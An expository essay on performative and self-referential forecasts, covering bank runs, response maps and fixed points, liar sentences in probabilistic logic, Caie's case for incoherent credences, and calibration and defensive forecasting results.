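# Self-referential and performative predictions as a test of non-exploitable beliefs

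## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts change the chance of the event they are about. Suppose a newspaper prints a 60% chance of a run on a bank, in which depositors rush to withdraw more money than the bank can pay out at once. Some readers withdraw their savings because of the forecast. The chance of a run now differs from what it would have been if the newspaper had printed 10%, or nothing. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use this example, with an AI system as the newspaper's forecaster, to study what they call performative predictions, which influence their own outcomes.

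The mechanism is much older than AI. A rumour that depositors will withdraw more than a bank can cope with may be a self-fulfilling prophecy that brings the bank down (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2022). In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) used a parable about the Last National Bank, which is sound in 1932 until a false rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money and makes the rumour true. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. He also named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it fails to come true. A warning of a bank run that prompts the authorities to lend the bank money in time would be an example.

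One test that philosophers and computer scientists use to judge a forecaster's probabilities treats them as prices at which anyone may bet, and accepts them if no bettor with limited resources can make unlimited profit. It is fairly clear why this should work for ordinary events, since bettors can profit from a price that persistently misjudges the event. The test's value is much less clear when the price influences the event. A price that nobody can profitably bet against might be accurate, or only hard to beat, or accurate because it caused the event, as when a high price on a bank's failure starts a run that ruins the bank.

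### Probabilities as prices

A ticket pays $1 if the run happens and nothing otherwise. On the betting interpretation of probability, a forecaster who gives the run a probability of 0.6 is willing to buy or sell that ticket for 60 cents. The buyer gains 40 cents if the run happens and loses 60 cents if it does not.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this reading to argue that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. Their argument relies on the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example. Someone who believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51 pays $1.02 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out $1, and so loses 2 cents whether or not the statement is true. In general, if a set of prices breaks the laws of probability, some combination of bets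 at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Conversely, if the prices obey the laws, no such combination exists, although according to the encyclopedia this holds only for a restricted range of bets.

The theorem does not help the newspaper much. The Dutch book argument rules out only inconsistent prices, and a forecaster can consistently price a run at 0.1 and no run at 0.9, or the reverse. Critics have also objected that people can decline to bet, so the possibility of a sure loss need not make their beliefs irrational. That objection seems weaker against a forecaster designed to work as a market, which posts a price for every statement and fills every order.

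A forecaster with limited computing power cannot fully meet the Dutch book standard. Suppose it prices the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 at 0.1. That is a sensible price for someone who has not calculated the digit, but anyone who has can win from the forecaster for certain. To escape every bet of this kind, the forecaster would have to know all logical truths in advance. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore sets a weaker standard. Its bettors, called traders, are strategies that must work out each day's orders in polynomial time, so the computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the forecaster only if it makes unbounded profit while risking a bounded loss. A forecaster can therefore make a few early blunders, which lose it only a finite sum, but it fails if it goes on forever making a kind of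 mistake that a fast strategy can spot. A forecaster of logical sentences that no trader can exploit is called a logical inductor.

### Response maps and fixed points

For each probability p that a forecaster might announce for an event, let f(p) be the event's probability after the announcement. The function f is the response map. For the return of Halley's comet it is flat, because announcements don't affect the comet's return. For a bank run it slopes upwards, and for a suicidal prophecy it slopes downwards.

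A fixed point is an announced probability p that equals f(p), the probability the event has once p is announced. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader can conclude nothing from a report p that may lie far from f(p). Readers can plan around a fixed point, since it is still right after everyone has seen it.

A fixed point can attract or repel nearby forecasts. Suppose the forecaster starts near a fixed point p* and repeatedly replaces the forecast p with f(p), the probability it produced. Close to p*, f is nearly a straight line with some slope s, so each round multiplies the distance from p* by about |s|. The distance shrinks if |s| < 1, making the fixed point attracting, and grows if |s| > 1, making it repelling.

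- The map f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p has its fixed point at 0.6, with slope 0.5. A forecaster who starts at 0.2 moves to 0.4, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.575, halving the error each time.
- The map f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p also has its fixed point at 0.6, but the slope is −0.5, as for a mildly self-defeating forecast. From 0.2 the forecasts go to 0.8, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.575, overshooting on alternate sides while they close in.
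- The map f(p) = 2p − 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1, has a fixed point at 0.5 with slope 2. A forecaster who starts at 0.51 moves to 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.82, and then sticks at 1.

The slope test is inconclusive when s is exactly 1 or −1. If f(p) = p, for example, every announcement comes true, so the forecast never moves. Whether a fixed point attracts forecasts depends on the updating procedure as well as the map. If f(p) = 2p − 0.5, a forecaster who knows the map can solve for the fixed point, 0.5, and make an exactly correct forecast, but one who searches for it by trial and error will not stay there.

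### Three cases

Three response maps are enough to bring out most of the differences between standards of good forecasting.

Case A is the liar sentence at level 0.8, a sentence that is true exactly when the forecaster gives it a probability below 0.8. It descends from the ordinary liar, "This sentence is false", which leads to contradiction because its truth would make it false and its falsity would make it true. The price version may look like wordplay, but formal languages produce such sentences easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) describes the standard method, diagonalisation, which turns a property that the language can express into a sentence equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. Arithmetic can describe computer programs, and a forecaster may be a computer program, so "the forecaster prices this sentence below 0.8" is a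 property of the right sort. (If the forecaster revises its prices daily, the sentence has to name a day.)

Unlike the ordinary liar sentence, the price version, "The price of this sentence is below 0.8", always has a definite truth value, because the price settles it. Announcing 0.79 makes the sentence certainly true, and announcing 0.8 makes it certainly false. No announcement is a fixed point, and each differs from the probability it produces by more than 0.2. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss the same sentence with a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 is a better test because a forecaster might announce 0.5 out of ignorance, but not 0.8.

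Case B is the truth-teller sentence at level 0.5, which is true exactly when the forecaster gives it a probability above 0.5. The sentence is true if the forecaster announces 1 and false if they announce 0, so both forecasts are fixed points, and nothing in logic or in the world favours either. Both attract as strongly as a fixed point can, because the map from forecast to outcome is flat around each of them. A forecaster who says 0.51 sees the sentence come out true and moves straight to 1, and one who says 0.49 moves straight to 0.

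Case C is the bank run, using the map that Oesterheld and colleagues made up for their newspaper example. Its fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Differentiating the formula gives slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 at these points, so 0.1 and 0.9 attract and 0.6 repels.

| Case | Probability of the event once p is announced | Fixed points | Slope at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: liar sentence, level 0.8 | 1 if p < 0.8, otherwise 0 | none | – |
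| B: truth-teller sentence, level 0.5 | 1 if p > 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| C: bank run | p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) | 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 |

In case C, the forecast a newspaper ends up with depends on where it starts. If it begins at 0.55 and repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability that forecast produced, it falls to about 0.22 after ten rounds and continues toward 0.1. If it begins at 0.65, it rises to about 0.83 after ten rounds and continues toward 0.9. The forecast changes slowly because the true probability of a run is always within about 8 percentage points of the announced one. The forecaster can therefore be nearly accurate with almost any number, even though the choice of number can move the chance of a run from roughly one in ten to nine in ten. For the liar sentence, by contrast, no forecast is accurate.

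### Why these cases test a standard of belief

An ordinary event has an outcome, or at least a chance, that doesn't depend on the forecast, and a good forecast matches it. Every sensible standard then gives the same number. If the event has probability 0.3 whatever the forecaster announces, then 0.3 is the only fixed point, the only price that offers bettors no expected profit, the forecast with the best expected score under any sensible scoring rule, and the value where a forecaster who learns from outcomes will settle. Because the standards agree, it is impossible to tell from such events whether a standard measures accuracy itself or some other quantity that happens to coincide with it.

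When the response map is not flat, there is no fact independent of the forecast for it to match, and the standards can conflict. In case B, the forecaster's announcement determines whether the sentence is true, so either answer satisfies the advice to "believe what is true", while in case A no answer does.

In the bank example, the forecaster can avoid the problem by keeping its estimate private or by forecasting what would happen if it published nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on AI forecasters took a route of this kind. But neither method tells depositors and regulators who act on a published forecast how likely a run is given that the forecast is public. Secrecy also doesn't help with the liar sentence, because its truth depends on the price itself, whether or not anyone reads it.

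### Five questions to put to any standard

A standard of good belief can handle these cases well in some respects and badly in others, so it helps to assess each one separately.

1. Does it always give an answer? A standard that accepts only fixed points has nothing to offer for the liar sentence. A standard that does have an answer there must have relaxed something, and it is worth finding out what.
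2. Is the answer accurate once announced? This asks for f(p) = p, or for a small gap between the two. It is stricter than asking whether the forecast agreed with the evidence beforehand, because the announcement is itself new evidence.
3. Is it the same for every implementation? Two forecasters may both satisfy the standard on the truth-teller sentence while one says 0 and the other says 1. Neither has made a mistake, but someone who knows only that a forecaster meets the standard cannot predict what it will say.
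4. Can it be learned from outcomes alone? A forecaster sees what followed the forecasts it made and never what would have followed the others. A newspaper that says 0.9 in case after case like C will see runs nine times in ten, and its records will contain no hint that 0.1 would have come true as well. Merton had this in mind when he wrote that the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right".
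5. Is the outcome it brings about acceptable? Both 0.1 and 0.9 are accurate forecasts in the bank-run case, and depositors have every reason to prefer the first.

A forecaster can reasonably aim only to be right, and leave the consequences to others, when only one forecast is right. In case C three forecasts are right, so accuracy cannot decide between them, and the choice will depend on the starting point, a detail of the algorithm, or a reward that happens to favour confident numbers. The last question is on the list for this reason. Oesterheld and colleagues say that, ideally, a very capable forecaster would not think about how to influence the world at all, and that failing this it should choose good fixed points over bad ones. They hope that good ones exist, but a response map can easily lack one. For example, a bank may be so fragile that only a high forecast of a run comes true.

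## Finding out whether any forecast can come true

A forecaster can announce a fixed point only if the response map has one, and some economists once doubted that any exist for social events. In a 1928 book on economic forecasting, the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that correct public forecasts of the economy are impossible in principle, because people who read a forecast change their plans, and they change them again if the forecaster corrects for this and publishes a new one. He compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty on the train to Dover. Holmes gets off early because he expects Moriarty to overtake him and wait at Dover. A cleverer Moriarty would foresee this and get off early too, and then a cleverer Holmes would stay on the train.

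In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a paper on public predictions in general, using a commodity market as their model, and Herbert Simon published one on election polls. Instead of repeatedly correcting a forecast for people's reactions to it, they looked for one that would still be right after people reacted. The philosopher Harel (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. A response map R gives the price or vote share that results from publishing a forecast P, so the forecast comes true if P = R(P). Grunberg and Modigliani added that a forecaster who can predict correctly in private must already know how people form expectations and act on them, and so can work out R too.

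Simon asked whether a pollster can publish a correct forecast when the poll itself moves votes. Some voters may join the candidate who is ahead in the poll (a bandwagon effect), while others may rally to the one who is behind (an underdog effect). Suppose, with invented numbers, that candidate A would win 56% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and that each point by which the forecast of A's share, P, exceeds 50 moves half a point of the vote. A's share is then 56 − 0.5(P − 50) with underdog voters and 56 + 0.5(P − 50) with bandwagon voters.

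| Published forecast for A (%) | Result with underdog voters (%) | Result with bandwagon voters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56 | 56 |
| 53 | 54.5 | 57.5 |
| 54 | **54** | 58 |
| 56 | 53 | 59 |
| 62 | 50 | **62** |

The private estimate of 56 is wrong in both columns once the pollster publishes it, but a published forecast of 54 comes true with underdog voters, and one of 62 comes true with bandwagon voters. Morgenstern's chain of corrections still occurs in this example, but it converges to the fixed point in each case because the slopes are −0.5 and 0.5, so each correction is half the size of the one before.

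### Why a continuous response map always has a fixed point

Grunberg and Modigliani's result holds if the quantity is bounded and the response is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. The response doesn't have to be a straight line.

The proof for a single probability is short. Let f be a continuous response map from [0, 1] to [0, 1], and let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the event's probability exceeds the forecast.

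- At p = 0, g(0) = f(0), which is at least 0 because no probability is negative.
- At p = 1, g(1) = f(1) − 1, which is at most 0 because no probability exceeds 1.
- The intermediate value theorem says that a continuous function cannot pass from one value to another without taking every value in between. So g(c) = 0 for some c between 0 and 1, and therefore f(c) = c.

On a graph, the response curve starts on or above the diagonal line f(p) = p and ends on or below it, so an unbroken curve has to meet the line. In the bank-run case, g(0) = 0.081 and g(1) = −0.054, so we can tell that some forecast comes true even before solving for the exact values of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The same argument works for a vote share between 0 and 100, or for a price with a floor and a ceiling.

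Showing that forecasts of several linked events can all come true requires a stronger theorem. Suppose a run on one bank makes a run on another more likely, and that publishing forecasts p and q for the two banks makes the probabilities of a run 0.1 + 0.5q and 0.1 + 0.8p, respectively. For any q, the forecaster can find a p that comes true, but publishing that p may make q wrong. Both forecasts must be right at once, as they are at p = 0.25 and q = 0.3.

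Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists whenever the response is continuous. It states that every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set in n-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Sets of forecasts are convex because any weighted average of two forecasts is also a forecast. Convexity is needed, since a quarter turn of a flat ring is continuous but moves every point. The theorem applies to any finite number of events, however their forecasts interact.

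### Why the liar sentence has none

The liar sentence at level 0.8 satisfies every condition except continuity. Its response map drops from 1 to 0 at 0.8, so the gap g falls from just over 0.2 to −0.8 without passing through 0.

A response map with a jump can still have fixed points. The truth-teller sentence's map, for example, jumps from 0 to 1 and has two. In fact, if f never decreases, it has a fixed point however many jumps it has. To see this, call a forecast p "low" if p ≤ f(p), so that 0 is low, and let c be the least upper bound of the low forecasts. For every low p, p ≤ f(p) ≤ f(c), so c ≤ f(c). Applying f to both sides gives f(c) ≤ f(f(c)), so f(c) is itself low and cannot exceed c. Hence f(c) = c. (This is a simple case of a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski.) So when the response is purely self-fulfilling, at least one forecast is accurate, even if people react abruptly.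 A response map can lack a fixed point only if it has a downward jump, where a slightly higher forecast makes the event much less likely.

### Filling in the jump

The standard repair replaces the response map f with a map F that can assign a set of values to a forecast. For the liar sentence, forecasts just below 0.8 produce 1 and those just above produce 0, so the repair assigns both values to 0.8 and then adds every value between them. F(0.8) is therefore the whole interval from 0 to 1, while at every other forecast F has the same single value as f. The graph of F has a vertical segment at 0.8, which crosses the diagonal at height 0.8.

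Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's to maps of this kind. Suppose F assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex set a non-empty convex subset of that set, and the graph of F is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. Then some point p belongs to F(p). The second step of the repair is needed because without it F(0.8) would contain only 0 and 1, so it would not be convex and would not contain 0.8. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) uses the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem for its existence proof. Logical inductors avoid such jumps by admitting only traders whose bets vary continuously with prices.

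Even with the repaired fixed point, announcing exactly 0.8 makes the liar sentence false. The repair adds only that 0.8 is a mixture of the outcomes on either side of the threshold, 80% of the outcome 1 and 20% of the outcome 0. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability for a new liar sentence on each of 100 days, 0.799 on 80 of them and 0.801 on the other 20. Then 80 sentences come true, and the average forecast, 0.7994, is almost exactly right. But each forecast is badly wrong, because anyone who can tell 0.799 from 0.801 knows that day's answer for certain. The value 0.8 is accurate only for someone who cannot see which side of the threshold the forecast is on.

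### A probability function that describes itself

This problem has an older form in logic. Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate, a formula that holds of exactly the language's true sentences, because the language could then state the liar paradox. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked whether a language could contain its own probability function instead. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted the work, describes the two usual responses to Tarski, which are to discuss truth only in a richer language or to leave some sentences neither true nor false. The second leaves many sentences about the language itself undefined, including harmless ones.

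Their construction starts from a theory that includes arithmetic and a function P that gives a probability to every sentence. P is coherent, meaning that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which the sentence φ is true, where a model is one way of interpreting the symbols. The language also has a symbol for P, so its sentences can mention their own probabilities. Here P(φ) is the actual number and P('φ') is the language's name for it.

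The obvious demand is that P should know its own values exactly. For all rational numbers a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that a liar sentence rules this out. Let G be the sentence "P('G') < 1". If P(G) is below 1, then P must give probability 1 to "P('G') < 1". That sentence is G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) is 1, then by the "if" half of the rule P cannot give probability 1 to "P('G') < 1", so P(G) is below 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

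Christiano and colleagues kept only one direction, now known as the reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Under the weaker principle, the liar sentence at level 0.8 must have probability exactly 0.8. If P(G) were above 0.8, P would be certain of this, and so certain that G was false, which would make P(G) equal to 0. If P(G) were below 0.8, P would be certain that G was true, which would make P(G) equal to 1. Setting P(G) = 0.8 leads to no contradiction. The principle makes P certain that its value for G lies in any interval with 0.8 strictly inside it, such as 0.79999 to 0.80001, but it does not apply to intervals that end at 0.8. P can therefore remain unsure whether that value is above or below 0.8. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, uses a sentence whose threshold is 30%. In that example, P assigns a 30% chance to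 its value being very slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance to its being very slightly over.

The existence proof applies Kakutani's theorem to whole probability functions. Each coherent function P′ is mapped to the set of coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P′(φ) < b. This set is non-empty and convex, and the map has a closed graph, so some P belongs to the set it maps to. This P satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence. The paper closes by calling Tarski's theorem, in some sense, "an artifact of the infinite precision demanded by reasoning about complete certainty".

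The drawback of allowing only an infinitely small error is that P gives G a probability of 0.8 even though G is false, since the actual value 0.8 is not below 0.8. In a model with only the ordinary whole numbers, any value below 0.8 is below it by at least 1/n for some n. P gives probability 0 to each of those possibilities, so together they also get probability 0. The 80% weight on G must therefore be on non-standard models, which contain numbers larger than every ordinary one and so allow infinitely small gaps. The post *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent P obeying the principle has all its weight on such models.

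P also cannot be certain that the reflection principle holds of it in general, because that would lead to a contradiction. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that P cannot give even a positive probability to its own coherence together with an internal version of the principle. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that a minimal set of axioms also becomes inconsistent if one adds the rule that whatever has probability 1 also has probability 1 of having probability 1.

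### Responses that jump in practice

The liar sentence jumps by construction, but whether people's reactions also jump is an empirical question. Harel reviews critics who say they often do. One of them, Henshel, suggested that Grunberg and Modigliani may have proved a flawless theorem that applies to no real cases. Harel is concerned with theories that forecast well until people believe them and act on that belief. For example, scientists once expected the snow leopard to die out, but conservation efforts stabilised its numbers. He sorts the self-defeating cases into weak, strong and vicious kinds.

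Weak reactions are predictable, and nobody is trying to prove the forecast wrong, but Harel argues that the response can still be discontinuous. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10%, and voters treat a forecast of 42.8752% as if it were 43%. Both examples break the theorem's conditions, but the error they cause seems small. If the response would be continuous except that votes must be whole, publishing the fixed point of the continuous response gives a forecast within half a vote of the result. Half a vote is 5 percentage points with ten voters and 0.00005 with a million. Rounding 42.8752 to 43 would move the result by about 0.06 of a point at the strength of reaction assumed in the table above.

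Harel's example from shops is more serious. Retailers charge $39.99 because they believe demand drops sharply at $40. Suppose a forecast of $40 or more put off enough buyers for the price to settle at $37, while any lower forecast let it rise to $41. Then no published forecast would come true. This requires many buyers to share one threshold. If thresholds vary from person to person, as they do in the model in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), the total reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. Harel claims only that weak reactions might make a correct forecast impossible, and that each case needs its own examination.

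Strong reactions are unpredictable because people invent new things. In Harel's example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it, and an engineer who believes the forecast then invents one that can. Harel concludes that nobody can define the response map in such cases, so a correct forecast is never possible. That seems too strong for probabilistic forecasts, because a forecaster who can't foresee the invention can still allow for the chance that someone will find a way to deflect the asteroid. Harel also grants that creative acts can upset forecasts that nobody reacts to. The possibility of inventions like the engineer's keeps the forecaster from knowing the response map, but a fixed point may still exist.

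A vicious reaction aims to prove the forecast wrong. Harel models it as a game in which a scientist publishes a value and an agent who controls the outcome then picks any other value, so the scientist always loses. Grunberg and Modigliani had seen this case and compared it to a game of matching coins in which one player must show their coin first, but they thought it unimportant in practice. Harel disagrees, suggesting that firms under a price cap may deliberately produce less than the regulator predicted to discredit the cap. He admits that shortages after price caps have other explanations and that firms would hide such a plan, so the evidence that this happens is thin. The forecast's error is limited if the agent has only partial control over the outcome. If growers can push the probability of a shortage only as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7, a forecast of 0.5 is never wrong by more than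 0.2, although there may still be no fixed point.

### Fixed points that nobody can find

Brouwer's theorem doesn't give a method for finding a fixed point. With one event and a known, continuous response map, the search is easy. The forecaster evaluates f at the midpoint of the interval, keeps the half in which g changes sign, and repeats. Ten evaluations narrow the location to about one part in a thousand. For many events, trying every combination of forecasts on a fine enough grid will find a nearly accurate set, but the number of combinations grows very fast with the number of events. Ten linked events on a grid of whole percentages give about 10²⁰. Exact fixed points can't always be computed. In 1963 Vladimir Orevkov constructed a computable continuous map of the square to itself that has no computable fixed point.

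No program can compute the self-describing function P exactly, either. When Yudkowsky announced P, he acknowledged that the proof establishes that something like it exists without showing how to compute it. A program that computed P could go through all sentences in turn, adding to the theory either the sentence or its negation, whichever it found to have a probability above one third given the choices so far. It would then generate a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves a limit for probability functions that, unlike P, interpret arithmetic by the ordinary numbers. No formula of arithmetic can define such a function over all the sentences of its language, because the formula would then define arithmetical truth and contradict Tarski's theorem, so no program can compute one, even by revising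 its answers forever.

For forecasts about people, the more pressing difficulty is that the forecaster doesn't know the response map. As Palacio-Vera points out, working out Grunberg and Modigliani's correct public forecast requires knowing every equation of the model, including how far people will believe the forecast. In his model of bank runs, depositors do whatever they expect others to do, so any forecast they fully believe comes true. But if they halve every forecast, an announcement that 7/8 of depositors will keep their money in the bank leads only 7/16 to do so, and the only forecast that comes true is 0. A forecaster that misjudged its own credibility would therefore pick the wrong number even if it understood banks perfectly.

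Trial and error may not find the fixed point either. Palacio-Vera studies "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded. Suppose that 60% of drivers take route A when expectations are right, and that each extra point of expected traffic on A drives one point away. If drivers expect 80%, only 40% come. If they then expect 40%, 80% come, and the cycle never ends. If drivers instead correct only a fraction α of their error each day, a gap of x between the expected share and 60% becomes (1 − 2α)x the next day, so it shrinks for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.25, the expected share goes from 80% to 70%, 65% and 62.5%, and settles towards 60% even though nobody has calculated it.

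## Betting against a forecast that decides the outcome

A forecaster that trades at its own prices loses money on average when announcing a forecast p produces a different probability f(p). A bettor who knows the response map f buys tickets when f(p) is above p and sells them when it is below, gaining |f(p) − p| per ticket on average. In the bank-run case, the forecaster can avoid the loss by announcing one of the three fixed points, but a liar sentence has no fixed point, so the bettor can profit from any price the forecaster announces.

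### A bettor who sees the exact price

Take the liar sentence, this time at level 0.5. The bettor buys one ticket if the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise.

- If the price p is below 0.5, the sentence is true. The bettor paid p for a ticket worth $1 and gains 1 − p, which is more than 50 cents.
- If p is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false. The bettor received p for a ticket worth nothing and gains at least 50 cents.

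Over 100 such sentences the forecaster loses at least $50, and the best it can do is to announce exactly 0.5 every time.

This bettor knows nothing about the world and makes only one comparison a day, so it still qualifies when the test is restricted to fast bettors, as Garrabrant and colleagues do. Every forecaster, good or bad, loses to it, so "never lose to any bettor" can't be the standard for sentences of this kind. The Dutch book argument doesn't help either, because this bettor chooses a side after seeing the price, which settles the outcome, and so beats even consistent prices.

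The same structure can arise without any formal language. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she can't hide how confident she is, so she gets the promotion exactly if her degree of belief that she will get it is below one half. A colleague who knew Alice's degree of belief could win money by betting with her on the promotion, however carefully she reasoned.

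### Caie's argument for incoherent beliefs

The philosopher Michael Caie argued in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that such cases can make it rational to have degrees of belief, or credences, that break the laws of probability. As Campbell-Moore explains it, Caie held that people should judge a set of credences only by how it would do in the worlds that could be actual if they adopted it.

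Calculating the errors for the liar sentence at level 0.5, here called L, shows why this favours incoherence. The error of a credence is its squared distance from 1 if the sentence is true and from 0 if it is false.

| Credence in L | Credence in not-L | L is then | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | true | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | true | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
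| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

Coherent credences in L and not-L must add up to 1, so the two errors are equal. Each is at least 0.25, so the best coherent total is 0.5. A person with incoherent credences still has an error of at least 0.25 on L, but can be exactly right about not-L.

The calculation is correct, but Campbell-Moore argues that Caie's criterion is not a good one, because in other cases it requires people to have negative credences, to give different credences to logically equivalent sentences, or to be wrong about their own credences. According to PhilPeople's summary, her 2015 reply to Caie adds that the criterion conflicts with Dutch book considerations and depends on how one measures error. The last row of the table shows the conflict with Dutch book considerations. Someone with those credences will pay $1.50 for a pair of tickets, on L and on not-L, that together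 always pay $1, so even a bettor who has never heard of the liar paradox can profit by selling them.

The way error is measured can change which beliefs count as more accurate. Suppose a person can either be off by 0.5 on one sentence and exactly right on another, or be off by 0.3 on both. Squared error favours the second option, with a total of 0.18 against 0.25. The logarithmic score, which is −ln of the credence given to the truth, favours the first, with a total of 0.69 against 0.71. Both measures are standard, so a rule for rational belief that depends on the choice between them looks fragile.

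Campbell-Moore suggests that people should instead use their current credences to judge possible ones. This brings back the instability. If Alice knows that her credence is 0.5, she knows she won't be promoted, so 0 looks like the most accurate credence. Once she moves to 0, she knows she will be promoted, so 1 looks best. Campbell-Moore connects this criterion with a theory in which probability assignments replace one another without end and it is hard to single out any of them as correct.

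She suggests that people should not bet with their credences in this case. Two other proposals have a similar effect. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, develops a semantics that gives some self-referential sentences only a range of probabilities, and Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues for suspending judgement about them. A price-setter could follow this advice by buying at the bottom of the range and selling at the top. If the range for L runs from 0 to 1, nobody can profit by trading with the price-setter, but the prices give no information about L. This may be the right attitude for Alice, but betting was a useful test because the forecaster had to post one price and fill every order, and this approach drops that requirement.

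### No deterministic forecaster is always calibrated

Forecasters of ordinary events face a version of the same obstacle. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. The statistician Philip Dawid studied this property in 1982. In 1985 David Oakes proved that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes, and Dawid's comment on the proof included a short construction that shows why.

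Dawid's sequence is built to defeat a particular forecasting method. Each day, the method makes a forecast from the outcomes so far, and the event happens if that forecast is below 0.5 and doesn't happen otherwise. In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) measure miscalibration by the gap between each number the forecaster has used and the fraction of times the event followed it, averaged over all days. On Dawid's sequence, that gap is at least 0.5 for every number.

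The result shows only that each method has some bad sequence. It is of little concern to a forecaster of ordinary weather, because the weather doesn't react to forecasts. But a forecaster who prices a new level-0.5 liar sentence every day produces exactly Dawid's sequence.

### Choosing forecasts at random

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration with high probability by choosing its forecasts at random, as long as whoever controls the outcome must act before seeing the chosen forecast. Foster simplified the method in 1999 so that the random choice is only between two neighbouring numbers.

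Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 0.1 and keeps a running total for each. After each day, it subtracts the forecast from the outcome, 1 or 0, and adds the result to that forecast's total. A positive total at 0.4 means that the event has happened on more than 40% of the days with that forecast. The total at 0 can never be negative, and the total at 1 can never be positive. So there are always two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has a total of zero or more and the upper has a total of zero or less. The forecaster picks randomly between these two, with probabilities that make their totals cancel on average.

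If the balance is +3 at 0.4 and −1 at 0.5, for example, the forecaster announces 0.4 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4, since 3 × 1/4 = 1 × 3/4. The squares of the two balances add up to 10. This sum rises on average to 10.43 if the event happens and to 10.38 if it doesn't. If the forecaster had announced 0.4 with certainty, the event would have raised the sum to 13.96. Because the sum of squares grows slowly whether or not the event happens, the balances grow much more slowly than the number of days. A fine enough grid and enough days can make the average error as small as one likes.

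The guarantee allows the outcome to depend on everything that has happened so far, and even on the probabilities with which the forecaster chooses. It fails if the outcome depends on the number drawn. The liar sentence at level 0.5 refers to the announced price, so it is true whenever the forecaster picks 0.4 and false whenever it picks 0.5. Each choice then makes its own account worse, and the sum of squares in the example rises to 11.93 on average. The forecaster is off by at least 0.5 every day, just as it would be without the randomness. Drawing a forecast at random also does not help a newspaper if its readers respond abruptly to the number it prints.

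A sentence can also refer to the forecaster's probabilities instead of the number it announces. One example is "The chance that the forecaster announces a number below 0.5 today is less than one half." Its truth doesn't depend on the number drawn, so the forecaster stays calibrated. But anyone who can run the forecaster's program can work out those chances, learn whether the sentence is true, and bet accordingly. Calibration compares outcomes only with the announced numbers, so it doesn't reveal mistakes that take other information to notice.

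### Limiting bettors to continuous stakes

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) keeps the forecaster deterministic and limits the bettor instead. It uses betting to test forecasts. If the forecasts are genuine probabilities, a bettor who starts with $1 and never goes into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, so reaching $100 is strong evidence against the forecasts. Conversely, for any very unlikely event named in advance, there is a betting strategy that makes the bettor rich if the event occurs.

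Each round of their game has three steps.

1. The bettor announces a stake function S, where S(p) is the number of tickets they will buy at price p. A negative number means selling. S must be continuous.
2. The forecaster announces a price p.
3. The outcome y, which is 1 or 0, is revealed, and the bettor's wealth changes by S(p) × (y − p).

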